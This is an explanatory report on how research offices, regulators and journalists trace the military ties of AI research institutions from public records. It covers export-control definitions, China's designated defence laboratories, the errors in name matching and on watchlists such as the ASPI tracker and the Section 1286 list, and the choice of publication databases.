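# Tracing the Military Links of AI Research Institutions from Public Records: Methods, Errors and Effects

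## What a military end user is, and what public records can show

Suppose a university must decide whether one of its computer scientists may write a paper on machine vision with a laboratory at a Chinese university. Its research office wants to know whether the laboratory works for the Chinese military, but has only public records to consult: the institutions that authors name on their papers, the funders they thank, the contracts that armies announce, patents, company registers, and government and institute watchlists of risky organisations. Universities, funding agencies, export officials, think tanks and journalists now use such records to trace military links. Most of the published work concerns China, though the method can be used for any country that publishes enough about itself.

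### The legal phrase and its limits

The office will probably borrow its question from export law and ask whether the laboratory is a "military end user". An end user is whoever finally receives and uses an exported item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, defines a military end user in section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. The definition covers a country's armed services, national guard, national police, and government intelligence or reconnaissance organisations. It also covers "any person or entity whose actions or functions are intended to support" a military end use. A military end use means building an item into a weapon or other article on the US Munitions List, or into a few related classes of controlled goods. It also covers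 any item that supports or contributes to the operation, maintenance, development or production of such articles.

The added clause is broad. In *BIS Issues FAQs Relating to the Military End Use/User Rules*, a summary of the official guidance, the law firm Baker McKenzie lists state-owned enterprises and other bodies that develop, produce, maintain or use military items. The definition sets no minimum amount of military work, so a company that makes one missile part among a thousand civilian products can meet it.

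The rule applies to seven countries: Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela. For China, it covers a set list of items, and BIS presumes it will refuse a licence. BIS also publishes a *'Military End-User' (MEU) List*. In August 2026 it consisted largely of aircraft and engine companies, with some research institutes and no universities. BIS warns exporters that the list is not exhaustive, so a partner that is not on it may still be a military end user.

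The definition may not matter for a joint paper. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, section 734.8 of the same regulations, excludes the results of fundamental research from export control if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper. BIS has also confirmed that a collaboration confined to fundamental research cannot trigger the licensing requirements of the Entity List, the main US export blacklist.

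The exemption covers the results of research, but not controlled technology that one partner gives another to carry it out. Results that the partners decide to keep proprietary become subject to the regulations again. A short delay while a sponsor checks for patentable material does not affect the exemption, but *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, a guide from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, explains that a project loses the exemption if it accepts limits on the citizenship of its team. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors* reproduces a neighbouring rule with a nearly identical definition of "military end user". That rule starts at five billion calculations a second, a speed that ordinary laptop chips passed long ago, so shipping processors to a partner laboratory can be restricted even when writing a paper with it is not.

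So in most cases the office can approve the paper without a licence, even if the partner is on the Entity List. It still has to decide whether it should, and the term "military end user" doesn't help much with that decision, because a university laboratory is rarely the end user. It is more like a supplier, or a supplier's supplier. For example, an army uses a target-recognition system, a company builds it, and a laboratory may have worked out the method years before.

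Regulators have struggled with the same difference. When BIS added 12 entities to the Entity List in 2025 for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips, it said they did this work for end users with close ties to China's military-industrial complex. BIS therefore listed them as suppliers. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* had proposed separate controls on "military-support end users". AUECO and COGR, two American associations that represent universities on export and research rules, objected that the definition was ambiguous. They also asked BIS to keep its proposed list of activities that do not count as support, fearing that a university might otherwise break the rules by presenting a published article in an online seminar.

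### How China ties civilian universities to defence

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the policy behind the PLA's dealings with civilian science. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping later took it up. The policy aims to join the defence and civilian sectors more closely, so that the PLA can use civilian technology and civilian organisations can compete for defence contracts. Chinese officials now use the phrase less in public, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals have stayed the same.

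The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) is the agency that extends this to universities. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), a database and report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found 101 agreements since 1999 under which SASTIND or its predecessor jointly supports 61 universities. Through these agreements, the agency funds defence-related fields of study, helps universities set up defence laboratories and makes it easier for them to join military projects. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026), a study by the non-profit Center for Research Security & Integrity, counts at least 58 civilian universities that SASTIND helps to run.

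Seven universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have much older and closer ties: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. They answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees SASTIND, rather than to the Ministry of Education. Harvard's Ash Center, in *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (2024), describes them as neither civilian universities nor purely military academies. Joske would go further and call them defence universities. Just under 30 per cent of their graduates who found jobs went into the defence research sector.

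China's policy of fusing military and civilian research is not enough reason to suspect every Chinese laboratory of working for the PLA. Even the more hawkish writers stop short of that conclusion. Stoff and colleagues note that the policy's logic, followed to the end, would lead there, but they add that institutions differ widely in their capacity and mandate to support defence programmes. Joske writes that military-civil fusion has broken down barriers in many universities but has not removed them everywhere.

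### Five claims of rising strength

The office needs a more exact question, because "This institution works for the military" can mean at least five things. These form a ladder of claims, each illustrated below with an example from AI.

1. The institution does defence research. Somewhere on campus, a department develops autopilots for military drones.
2. This laboratory, or this author, does defence research. The machine-vision group that wants to write the paper also works on target recognition for the navy.
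3. The two sides worked together on this piece of research. The foreign computer scientist and that laboratory jointly developed a new method for detecting objects in images.
4. The institution sold AI work to the military. An air force unit paid the university for decision-support software.
5. The military uses this result. The object-detection method from the joint paper runs on drones in service.

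These claims do not quite form a strict sequence, since a university can sell software to an air force while its vision group has nothing to do with the sale. Still, the later claims are harder to support, and a different kind of record is relevant to each.

The evidence for the first is institutional: who supervises the university, what it spends and which security credentials it holds. Joske reports that Harbin Institute of Technology spent 52 per cent of its research budget on defence in 2018, and Beihang roughly 60 per cent. But the other 48 per cent of Harbin's research money went elsewhere, and a paper on image recognition could have come from either part. The claim is weaker still for universities with fewer defence ties. SASTIND's agreements include Tsinghua and Peking universities, and more than 150 universities held credentials for classified weapons work by late 2017. A test that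 flags so many leading institutions does little to distinguish one joint paper from another.

It is often easier to establish whether a particular laboratory does defence research, because the Chinese state officially designates some laboratories for it. Joske identified more than 160 of them inside civilian universities. Stoff and colleagues started from about 200 known or suspected defence laboratories, looked for an official designation for each one that appeared in their publication data, and ended with 45 that had written papers with American institutions. Regulators also distinguish between a laboratory and its parent institution. For encryption exports, BIS treats a university as a "less-sensitive" government end user but a government research institute inside the same university as a more sensitive one. For an individual author, the evidence is earlier affiliations or a seat on one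 of the PLA's expert advisory committees, where Joske found hundreds of scientists from the Seven Sons.

Stoff and colleagues argue that a defence laboratory exists to develop military applications, so an American partner must assume that it will look for them in everything it studies, even renewable energy. This is a reasonable argument about risk, because outsiders cannot trace how a result is used within a closed system, and the designation is the best public clue to its use. But the designation does not show that any given paper had a military purpose. Stoff and colleagues also report that many of these laboratories work in civilian fields, and that outsiders do not know China's criteria for awarding the designation.

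Joint research leaves the clearest trace, a published paper with both names on it. Stoff and colleagues still call publication data "a crude measure", since they show little about what the collaboration involved. They left out papers with more than 15 authors, assuming that two people on such a long list might not have had any real exchange.

Sales appear in award notices, the public announcements of who won a military purchase contract. McFaul and colleagues found one in which Harbin Engineering University won a contract for a model to help swarms of underwater drones reorganise their missions. Such a notice is good evidence that the university sold AI work to the PLA, but it does not show whether the model performed as promised or was ever used at sea.

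This is why so few records bear on the fifth claim. A contract shows a purchase, and a patent shows that someone claimed an invention. A citation in a military journal shows at most that an officer knew of the paper. To show that a military uses a particular result, an investigator would want something like a technical specification that names the method or a piece of equipment that contains it, and militaries seldom release either.

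The same ladder applies to American universities, and much of their record is easier to read. The US military pays for a good deal of academic research, including AI research, and researchers usually print the grant number at the end of the paper. Stoff and colleagues looked up such numbers on usaspending.gov, a federal website that lists each grant's amount, period, recipient and project description. The Defense Department grants credited in their set of papers, which Americans wrote with Chinese defence laboratories, were worth about $96 million. A research office in Beijing could find out in an afternoon whether an American computer vision group takes money from the US Navy. Any comparison of countries by their visible military links will therefore partly measure how much each country discloses.

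### Mistakes, and who can afford them

A screener can report a link that does not exist, which is a false positive, or miss a real one, which is a false negative. Suppose a research office checks 100 proposed partners, of which 10 are defence laboratories. Its method flags 12 of them, 8 correctly, so it has 4 false positives and 2 false negatives. Its precision, the share of reported links that are real, is 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. Its recall, the share of real links that it reported, is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent.

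Now let the office get nervous and flag every partner at a university that SASTIND helps to run. It flags 40 and catches all 10 defence laboratories. Recall rises to 100 per cent and precision falls to 25, which means 30 groups of scientists under suspicion for their employer's paperwork. Precision also depends on which claim the flag is supposed to support. If the military uses the results of just one of the original 12 laboratories, then as evidence of military use those flags have a precision of 8 per cent, though the office has not changed a single one of them. (The base rate, the share of partners with a real link before anyone looks, shifts these figures as well.)

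An office can estimate precision by rechecking its flags one at a time. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has found the missed links. McFaul and colleagues used 2,857 public award notices and no classified ones, and they conclude that their data almost certainly understate what the PLA buys.

How much error is tolerable depends on the decision. A university or funding agency weighing a grant can accept a fair number of false positives if a flag only starts a discussion with the applicant. It can ask what the partner does, move the work to a less sensitive topic, or, as Joske suggests, add a clause that ends the agreement if signs of a military end use appear. Evidence about an institution is enough to prompt these questions, but it is weak grounds for an outright refusal, which takes a project away from a scientist.

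Section 744.21 requires an exporter to get a licence for a listed item when it has "knowledge" that the item is going, even in part, to a military end use or end user. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the standard requires evidence about the particular buyer and item, but not proof. The committee that runs the Entity List adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, as the Federal Register (2025) records, so a false positive on that list can last for years.

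A journalist has the least room for error, because reporting that a named professor builds software for the PLA is a public accusation, and a correction will not reach everyone who read the story. The journalist needs evidence about that professor's own work. To report that the PLA uses the software, the journalist also needs evidence of that use.

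## Identifying the institution: names, parent bodies and watchlists

The research office's first public record of its proposed partner is the affiliation line on the partner's earlier papers, which might read "National Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on Multispectral Information Processing, School of Artificial Intelligence and Automation, Huazhong University of Science and Technology". This line names a laboratory within a school within a university. Huazhong is a large civilian university in Wuhan that also teaches economics and medicine, but the laboratory is an officially designated defence laboratory, which a foreign reader could hardly guess from its English name. Before the office checks any watchlist, it has to decide which of these bodies its question is about and find that body's Chinese name.

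### University, school or laboratory

The university is the easiest part of an affiliation to look up, because papers almost always name it, its name is fairly stable, and most watchlists work at that level. But a search by university also includes researchers in unrelated fields, such as economists. Searching by laboratory avoids this but misses defence researchers who list only their university.

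An invented example shows how large the trade-off can be. Suppose a university publishes 1,000 papers a year with foreign co-authors, and 50 of them come from groups that also do defence research. Of those 50 papers, 30 list the university's defence laboratory as an affiliation, 10 list only the school that houses it, and 10 list only the university. The school as a whole accounts for 200 of the 1,000 papers.

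| Level of the search | Papers flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 30 | 30 | 100% | 60% |
| School | 200 | 40 | 20% | 80% |
| University | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100% |

A flag counts as correct here only if it supports the second claim on the ladder, the one about the laboratory or the author.

The results of real searches shrink in the same way. Jeffrey Stoff counted about 27,000 papers that American institutions wrote with Chinese bodies tied to the military or to defence research. When he and his colleagues later counted only papers written with designated defence laboratories, 1,793 remained. They point out that many Chinese laboratories without the designation run classified programmes or work with the PLA, so the smaller count isn't necessarily more accurate.

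A sensible office would search by university to collect candidates, then check the laboratory before drawing any conclusion about a person. It can stop at the university level only when the whole university belongs to the armed forces, as the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha does.

Software mostly helps identify the university or institute as a whole. The Research Organization Registry (ROR), a free public register, gives each one a permanent identifier and stores its alternative names, so a program can recognise "Huazhong Univ Sci & Tech" and 华中科技大学 as the same place. But ROR mostly lists whole organisations, so Huazhong's defence laboratory and its economics school share an identifier. ROR also records nothing about military ties. Someone who reads Chinese still has to identify the laboratory or school and check for those ties.

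### Four kinds of defence laboratory

China ranks its laboratories by administrative level. *The PRC State & Defense Laboratory System*, an overview from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, lists them from highest to lowest as state, provincial and ministerial, and municipal laboratories, followed by those that a university or institute runs for itself. The term "state key laboratory" therefore refers to a laboratory's rank, not to whom it works for.

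Stoff and colleagues recognise four kinds of laboratory with the separate defence designation. The counts below are for the 45 laboratories in their study.

- Defence science and technology key laboratories (国防科技重点实验室) make up 21 of the 45. SASTIND, the defence science agency, set them up together with the body that is now the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, China's top military authority. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), a directory by Matthew Bruzzese, dates the first of them to 1991.
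- Defence key discipline laboratories (国防重点学科实验室) account for five. Most sit inside the Seven Sons of National Defence, and each works on one defence technology. The Air Force centre suspects that they rank below state key laboratories, but Stoff and colleagues think that they do much the same job.
- "Type B" key laboratories of the Ministry of Education account for 15. They are the only kind without a military-linked supervisor. The ministry nonetheless certifies that their main work is defence research.
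- State key laboratories that answer to SASTIND, but have no mention of defence in their official titles, account for the last four.

The Type B laboratories are the easiest to miss because the Ministry of Education also runs ordinary key laboratories, and none of the 15 uses "Type B" in its English name. Two examples are Wuhan University's Key Laboratory of Aerospace Information Security and Trusted Computing and Hangzhou Dianzi University's Key Laboratory of Complex Systems Modeling and Simulation.

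The other kinds are only a little more visible. According to Stoff and colleagues, just two of the 45 laboratories use "defence" or "national defence" in any English name, one at the PLA Air Force Engineering University and one at Harbin Institute of Technology. Their appendix, however, lists a third, at Southwest University of Science and Technology, which has published as the "Nuclear Waste and Environmental Safety Key Laboratory of Defense".

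However, the English name often still hints at the defence link. The Chinese characters 国防科技 mean "national defence science and technology", and translations that omit "national defence" produce awkward names such as "Science and Technology on Plasma Dynamics Laboratory". Fifteen of the 21 defence science and technology key laboratories have "science and technology" somewhere in their English names. Three of the five defence key discipline laboratories use "Fundamental Science on" in the same awkward way. Such wording is a good reason to look up the Chinese name, though it doesn't prove a defence link by itself.

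Stoff and colleagues write that Chinese institutions deliberately drop the word "defense" from their English names to avoid foreign scrutiny. That may well be true of many, but the word is also often missing from Chinese names, which are hardly meant for foreign readers. For example, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *CASI database of China's National Defense Industrial Base* lists a missile-maker's laboratory for aerospace systems simulation, whose Chinese name appears much more often without 国防科技 ("national defense science and technology"). The omission could be secrecy towards everyone or the ordinary habit of shortening a long title. Either way, a research office that searches Chinese sources for 国防 will also miss laboratories.

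### Two AI laboratories, step by step

The Huazhong laboratory works on multispectral images, which record several bands of light, including some that the eye cannot see. The same methods can help to survey crops or find a vehicle under a camouflage net. The laboratory's full Chinese name is 多谱图像信息处理技术国防科技重点实验室, the national defence science and technology key laboratory of multispectral image information processing technology. Stoff and colleagues also found two shorter Chinese names and an English one, "National Key Laboratory of Science & Technology on Multispectral Information Processing", all of which omit "national defence". They place the laboratory in the university's School of Artificial Intelligence and Automation and cite four pages of the Air Force directory for the laboratory's designation.

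The office can then check the name against the *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called. The Section 1286 list covers foreign institutions with which researchers funded by the department may not collaborate. It includes the laboratory, but with "Multi-spectral" hyphenated and "and" in place of the ampersand, so a program that looks for identical text will report no match. Deciding which differently written names refer to the same institution, known as entity matching, usually begins by removing such differences. If the program puts every name in lower case, replaces "&" with "and" and deletes hyphens, the two names become identical.

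The second laboratory belongs to NUDT and works on information systems engineering. Its Chinese name is 信息系统工程国防科技重点实验室, and its scientists have published in English under the names "National Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering" and "Science and Technology on Information Systems Engineering Laboratory". In Chinese-language journals, many of them include "national defence" in the name, and Stoff and colleagues cite a 2012 article as an example. An author's own statement is good evidence for the time when it was published.

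Standardizing the spelling would not turn either English name from the papers into the one on the Section 1286 list, "Defense S&T Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering". The list gives no alternative names or parent university for this laboratory, and a looser search for "information systems engineering" would pick up civilian departments around the world. A match is still possible through the parent body, NUDT, which has its own entry on the list.

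### When the name does not settle it

China's Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology has a high-power microwave laboratory with the same name as one at the Institute of Applied Electronics of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Stoff and colleagues could not establish whether these were two laboratories or one. They treated them as two and assigned the papers in their collection to the Northwest Institute because the papers listed that affiliation.

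The decision seems fair, and a watchlist result can depend on it. The Section 1286 list of July 2026 includes the China Academy of Engineering Physics and an applied electronics institute under it, but not the Northwest Institute. A screener who matched on the laboratory's name alone could report a paper as a collaboration with a listed body when its authors worked elsewhere.

The Ministry of Education runs the Key Laboratory of Information Fusion Technology at Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons. Information fusion means combining data from several sensors, such as radar and cameras, into one picture, and the field overlaps heavily with AI. An archived university page describes the laboratory as committed to "serving national defense science and technology". Stoff and colleagues judged that defence research was its main purpose, but they found no sign that it is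 a Type B laboratory. They could not explain why it lacked the designation and left it out of their statistics.

The exclusion follows their rule, but a reader who relied on their list of 45 would wrongly conclude that the laboratory was civilian. The second claim on the ladder does not require an official designation, and for this laboratory the description of its mission is better evidence than the lack of one. The designation is a convenient test because a third party can check it, but a laboratory without it can still do defence work.

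### How good the proof is

Stoff and colleagues cite a source for each of their 45 designations, but the sources vary considerably in quality. The best come from the Chinese government or the host institution. For example, a list on the Ministry of Science and Technology's website gives SASTIND as the supervisor of the welding laboratory at Harbin Institute of Technology.

An archived copy of an official page is nearly as good a source as the original for the date on the copy. Peking University's Advanced Technology Institute once posted a list of laboratories that included a radiochemistry laboratory with the letters "GF" in the middle of its Chinese title. GF is short for *guofang*, national defence, so a search for the Chinese characters for *guofang* would have missed it.

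Six designations, including Huazhong's, depend entirely on the Air Force directory, a specialist source with Chinese references that an office can check. Three Type B designations, at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Xi'an Jiaotong and Xidian universities, depend on a single list that someone posted on Toutiao, a Chinese news app. Two more, at Shandong University, come from an archived page of a cement trade site. For a communications laboratory in Chengdu, the study cites a list on a higher-education website and a news item on another university's site, which could be independent sources or copies of the same list.

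Reposted lists are often accurate, but readers cannot tell who compiled them or when. They are enough reason to ask the partner about a possible military link. A journalist who wants to print "defence laboratory" beside a scientist's name should first have an official page or the full Chinese title from the laboratory's own papers.

The study's evidence is weakest for one of its most important entries, the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University, which wrote more papers with Americans than any other laboratory in the study. Stoff and colleagues concede that no current authoritative source attaches "national defence" to its name. They base its inclusion on its mission and on defence projects, some of them classified, that its researchers have led. This supports the claim that the laboratory does defence research, but it is weaker evidence that the state officially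 designates it as a defence laboratory, which is the study's criterion for inclusion.

Even official sources can be out of date. A web page from 2008 can prove that a laboratory was a defence key laboratory then, but not that it still was when a 2025 paper was published. Bruzzese's directory has a separate section on former defence key laboratories. China is also merging its civilian and defence key laboratories into a new national system, which will make the old titles less useful.

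Citing a web page as evidence can also lead to its removal. According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion*, some key Chinese government and university websites disappeared after ASPI cited them in the first version of its tracker in 2019. ASPI has kept the dead links because some are the last public trace of facts such as a university's security clearance. Researchers should therefore save a copy of a page before publishing a link to it.

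### Cover names

The laboratories discussed so far are real, though part of their names was left out. Some PLA authors instead named institutes that existed only on paper. Alex Joske's *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), an ASPI report on PLA scientists who studied and worked at foreign universities, describes the practice. PLA authors used "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute" for the PLA's Information Engineering University and "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology" for the Rocket Force Engineering University. Both sound like the names of ordinary civilian institutes, of which Chinese cities have hundreds.

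A search for defence words will miss a name like that, so the screener needs a table of known cover names. The Department of War gives the Zhengzhou institute as an alternative name for the Information Engineering University, but gives none for the Rocket Force university. A match against its list would catch only one of Joske's two examples. The list also places the Information Engineering University under the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which China dissolved in April 2024, so a match could miss papers that use a newer form of the name.

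These cases are historical, and a current paper with an obscure affiliation usually comes from a real but little-known institute. Before suspecting a cover name, the office can check whether the institute has its own address, website, staff and students. If it has none of these, and the authors who list it also publish under a military university's name, the suspicion has some basis.

### The ASPI tracker

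Few universities will trace laboratories one by one, so most begin with a watchlist. The ASPI tracker is the most detailed watchlist of Chinese universities. It includes institutions with military or security links, or a known connection to espionage or human rights abuses. ASPI's analysts use a matrix to rate the risk of working with each institution as low, medium, high or very high. The factors include the number of defence laboratories and defence research topics, partnerships with the defence industry, the agency in charge, and known cases of espionage or other alleged misconduct.

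They also make adjustments case by case. Shanghai University has a "high" rating partly because of its links to China's territorial claims in the South and East China seas. Those links may be a good reason for a government to be wary of the university, but they have no bearing on whether a computer scientist there works for the PLA. Anyone who sees only the word "high" cannot tell which of these concerns the rating reflects.

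ASPI's tracker covers more than 180 institutions, after an expansion in September 2025 that added about 20 and rewrote more than 60 profiles. In September 2026, ASPI added eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau and 16 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including the Institute of Automation, a major centre of AI research. The academy is a state body that runs more than 140 research institutes. ASPI profiles the academy and its institutes but gives them no risk rating.

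An ASPI profile can list ordinary academic exchanges as well as evidence of defence work. In November 2026, ASPI added a computer vision laboratory to the defence laboratories of Northwestern Polytechnical University. In the same update, it added a joint engineering college with the Politecnico di Torino to the page on Tongji University. ASPI puts these two kinds of entry under different headings, and anyone who uses the profiles should respect the headings.

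ASPI says that the tracker is "not a blacklist" and is not a tool for profiling individuals. The US State Department helped pay for the original version. Most of the tracker has been behind a paywall since the expansion. ASPI's *Help & Support* says this is because ASPI needs steady income and other publishers keep reusing its work. Only the profiles of Harbin Institute of Technology, Peking University and Shanghai University remain free. A scientist at Huazhong whose application stalls over a rating has to buy a licence to read the reasons for it. This is awkward because universities use the tracker to make decisions about other people.

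### Government lists

When BIS adds a name to the Entity List, its export blacklist, it cites particular conduct as the reason. In September 2025, for example, it added the chip company Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics for acquiring American items "in support of China's military modernization". Military work is only one possible reason for listing, and a university may be missing from the list just because nobody has caught it buying controlled equipment.

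Canada uses its Named Research Organizations list to screen grant applications in sensitive fields. According to OpenSanctions, a service that republishes official lists as data, the list covers universities, institutes and laboratories whose military, defence or state security connections could endanger Canada's national security. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) explain that an organisation had to meet some combination of indicators to be listed. Officials disclosed only one example, whether a public institution has openly said that it does research at the behest of a foreign military or security body. They kept the other indicators secret so that foreign governments could not work around them.

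According to the notes, the first version of Canada's list has few Russian names because Canadians had almost stopped working with Russians in sensitive fields. It has no private companies because officials first wanted to see how foreign governments would react. Officials also began with only the highest-risk organisations. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is on a US list but not on Canada's, and Public Safety Canada says the American decision concerned an entirely separate issue. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns researchers that partners not on the list may still present risks.

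Of the 103 institutions that Canada considered most dangerous in 2024, only 33 were also on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, and 16 were on the Pentagon's list. Since the indicators are secret, an outsider can't tell which government had better reasons.

### The Section 1286 list

The Section 1286 list takes its name from a section of the US defence budget law for 2019. The Department of War published the latest version, which names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, on 23 July 2026. Frontado (2026), in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*, counts 88 in mainland China. The rest include the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, both strong in computer science.

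The 1286 list began with the Seven Sons and a few PLA academies. According to Kharon, a company that sells screening data, it then grew to include dozens of military schools and defence laboratories and, from 2025, civilian universities. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) records Chongqing University and Dalian University of Technology among the additions of June 2025. Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University followed in 2026.

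The department says it has "confirmed" that all 130 institutions engage in activities that make the misappropriation of US-funded research more likely, but it did not publish the evidence for any of them. Frontado explains that the grounds can include passing on sensitive technology, links to a foreign military or intelligence service, or taking part in a state programme that recruits scientists abroad. A university could therefore be listed without any claim that it does military research. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security.

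Kharon offers some evidence of its own. At Shanghai Jiao Tong, it reports, a national laboratory in the School of Materials Science and Engineering took part in hypersonic weapons research, and at least five schools hold licences for military-quality work. For Fudan it cites the School of Microelectronics, which gives military-civil fusion as one of its guiding goals, and Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, whose customers include the PLA. (How far a university answers for a company that bears its name is a matter for company records.)

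There is good evidence that Shanghai Jiao Tong does defence research, and the Fudan evidence is weaker. Neither shows anything about a particular AI group. The evidence also doesn't show why the department acted, since a vendor's reasons for agreeing with a decision may differ from the department's reasons for making it.

The list also has mistakes that could mislead software. For the Air Force Command College, the Chinese name column contains 院校代码, which means "institution code" and looks like a heading copied from a form. A high-pressure physics centre in Beijing appears as a "High Voltage" centre, because the Chinese word 高压 can mean either. Hangzhou Dianzi University is misspelled as "Hangzhao", and Xi'an Jiaotong as "Xi'an Jiatong". The worst mistake is giving "Xi'an University of Technology" as another name for Xi'an Technological University (西安工业大学), because it is the name of a different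 university (西安理工大学). Software that relies on the alternative names will wrongly flag that university's scientists.

A vaguer entry affects many more people. The list has "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates", followed by ten named bodies, which include the Institute of Computing Technology but not the Institute of Automation. If the entry covers the whole academy, and not only those ten, a Pentagon-funded researcher may not work with the Institute of Automation. USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* (2026), a compliance page from the University of Southern California, lists the affiliates separately, which fits the narrower reading. In October, a congressional committee also asked the department to add 14 more of the academy's institutes, which it would hardly have needed to do if the whole academy were already on the list. Still, the text permits both readings, and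 a cautious university may well choose the wider one.

### Where the lists disagree

The table compares four universities with large AI programmes. The second column lists only the designated defence laboratories that Stoff and colleagues found among co-authors of American scientists, so a university with an empty entry may still have one.

| University | Section 1286 list, July 2026 | Laboratories in Stoff and colleagues | ASPI tracker |
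|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT | Whole university, and its information systems laboratory separately | Information systems engineering; ceramic fibres | Profile as a military institution |
| Huazhong | Multispectral laboratory only | Multispectral information processing | Profile; a computer science centre added in 2026 under dual-use research |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Whole university | Micro- and nanofabrication (shared with Peking University); hydrodynamics | Profile with a section on espionage or misconduct |
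| Tsinghua | Only its Center for International Security and Strategy | None | Profile; robotics centres added in 2026 under dual-use research |

All the lists agree on NUDT, which is part of the PLA. The Pentagon's treatment of Huazhong and Shanghai Jiao Tong is odd. At Huazhong it lists only the designated laboratory, which works on images, a central area of AI. At Shanghai Jiao Tong, whose two designated laboratories make tiny structures and study water flow, it lists the entire university, including the computer scientists. A language researcher at Huazhong is therefore free to work with a Pentagon-funded American, while one at Shanghai Jiao Tong is not. Unpublished evidence may justify this, but on the public record the difference depends more on whether the department chose to list a laboratory or a whole university than on anything about the two researchers.

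Tsinghua's entry is odder. The department lists a centre for international strategy but no engineering laboratory, although Tsinghua has a SASTIND agreement and a full ASPI profile. A screener who searched for "Tsinghua University" and ignored the rest of the entry would wrongly bar thousands of scientists and engineers.

How complete a list looks also depends on whether laboratories count as covered when only their parent institution is listed. In February 2026, Stoff and colleagues complained that only six of their 45 laboratories were on the Section 1286 list. They presumably counted only laboratories listed by name, since 13 of the 45 belong to the Seven Sons, which were already on the list. The July version covers 31 of the 45, 30 through a parent institution and Huazhong's under its own name. The 14 it leaves out include two laboratories at Peking University and the powder metallurgy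 laboratory at Central South, although it does name another Central South laboratory, which works on lightweight structural materials.

When several lists agree, the office should check what evidence each relies on and count shared evidence only once, because the lists may draw on one another. Public Safety Canada notes that the Pentagon's list draws on the Entity List, and that allied governments are building on one another's work. Stoff and colleagues compiled their candidates partly from the ASPI tracker and the Air Force directory, then cited the directory as proof for several of them. John Sava, one of the three compilers, is the senior investigator of the House Select Committee on China, which also asks the Pentagon to add names. A single old web page can therefore be the source for entries on four lists.

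That committee now wants a much longer list. In October 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, asked the Pentagon to add 62 laboratories and 58 universities along with the 14 academy institutes (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions*, 2026). The stated reason for adding the universities is that SASTIND co-administers or jointly supports them. This is evidence for only the lowest claim on the ladder, but the request would apply a ban to every scientist at those universities. The 62 laboratories are a better fit for the list, since the committee describes them as designated for national defence and working on weapons-related technology.

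Because some lists change every year, the office should also keep a copy of each version it uses and compare every paper with the version in force when the authors did the work. Fudan, for example, joined the Section 1286 list on 23 July 2026. An American who published with a Fudan computer scientist that spring was not working with a listed institution, but a search of the current list would suggest otherwise.

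## Collecting papers and identifying their authors

Once the research office has identified the institution, it needs the partner's papers, because a laboratory's publications usually reveal more about its work than its name does. The office has to choose a database, decide which papers count as AI, and work out which of the many papers by a "Wei Zhang" were written by the one who wants to collaborate.

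### Choosing a database

Most offices would start with OpenAlex, an index of scientific publications that anyone can search for free. OpenAlex (2026) counted 477 million works in January and announced that it would charge enterprise users per query. Its main competitors, Scopus, Web of Science and Dimensions, sell subscriptions, although Scopus allows some automated searches for free.

A database's size is a poor guide to how well it covers AI research. Researchers in the field publish mostly at conferences, as preprints (papers posted online before a journal or conference has accepted them) and in a few journals that run their own websites. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, compared the two databases on 2,032 leading journals for 2020 to 2025. OpenAlex had more items than Scopus for 81 per cent of the journals,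 partly because it also indexes meeting abstracts and obituaries. But for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, one of the field's main journals, OpenAlex had 91 items and Scopus had 2,022. Most of this gap is probably because the journal doesn't register DOIs, the permanent identifiers that OpenAlex relies on for much of its data.

OpenAlex is stronger on preprints. In late 2025 it added 192 million works from university repositories and DataCite, which registers DOIs for many preprints. Borrego and Urbano (2025) note in *OpenAlex* that these records have poorer metadata and are kept in a separate expansion set, so an ordinary search can miss them.

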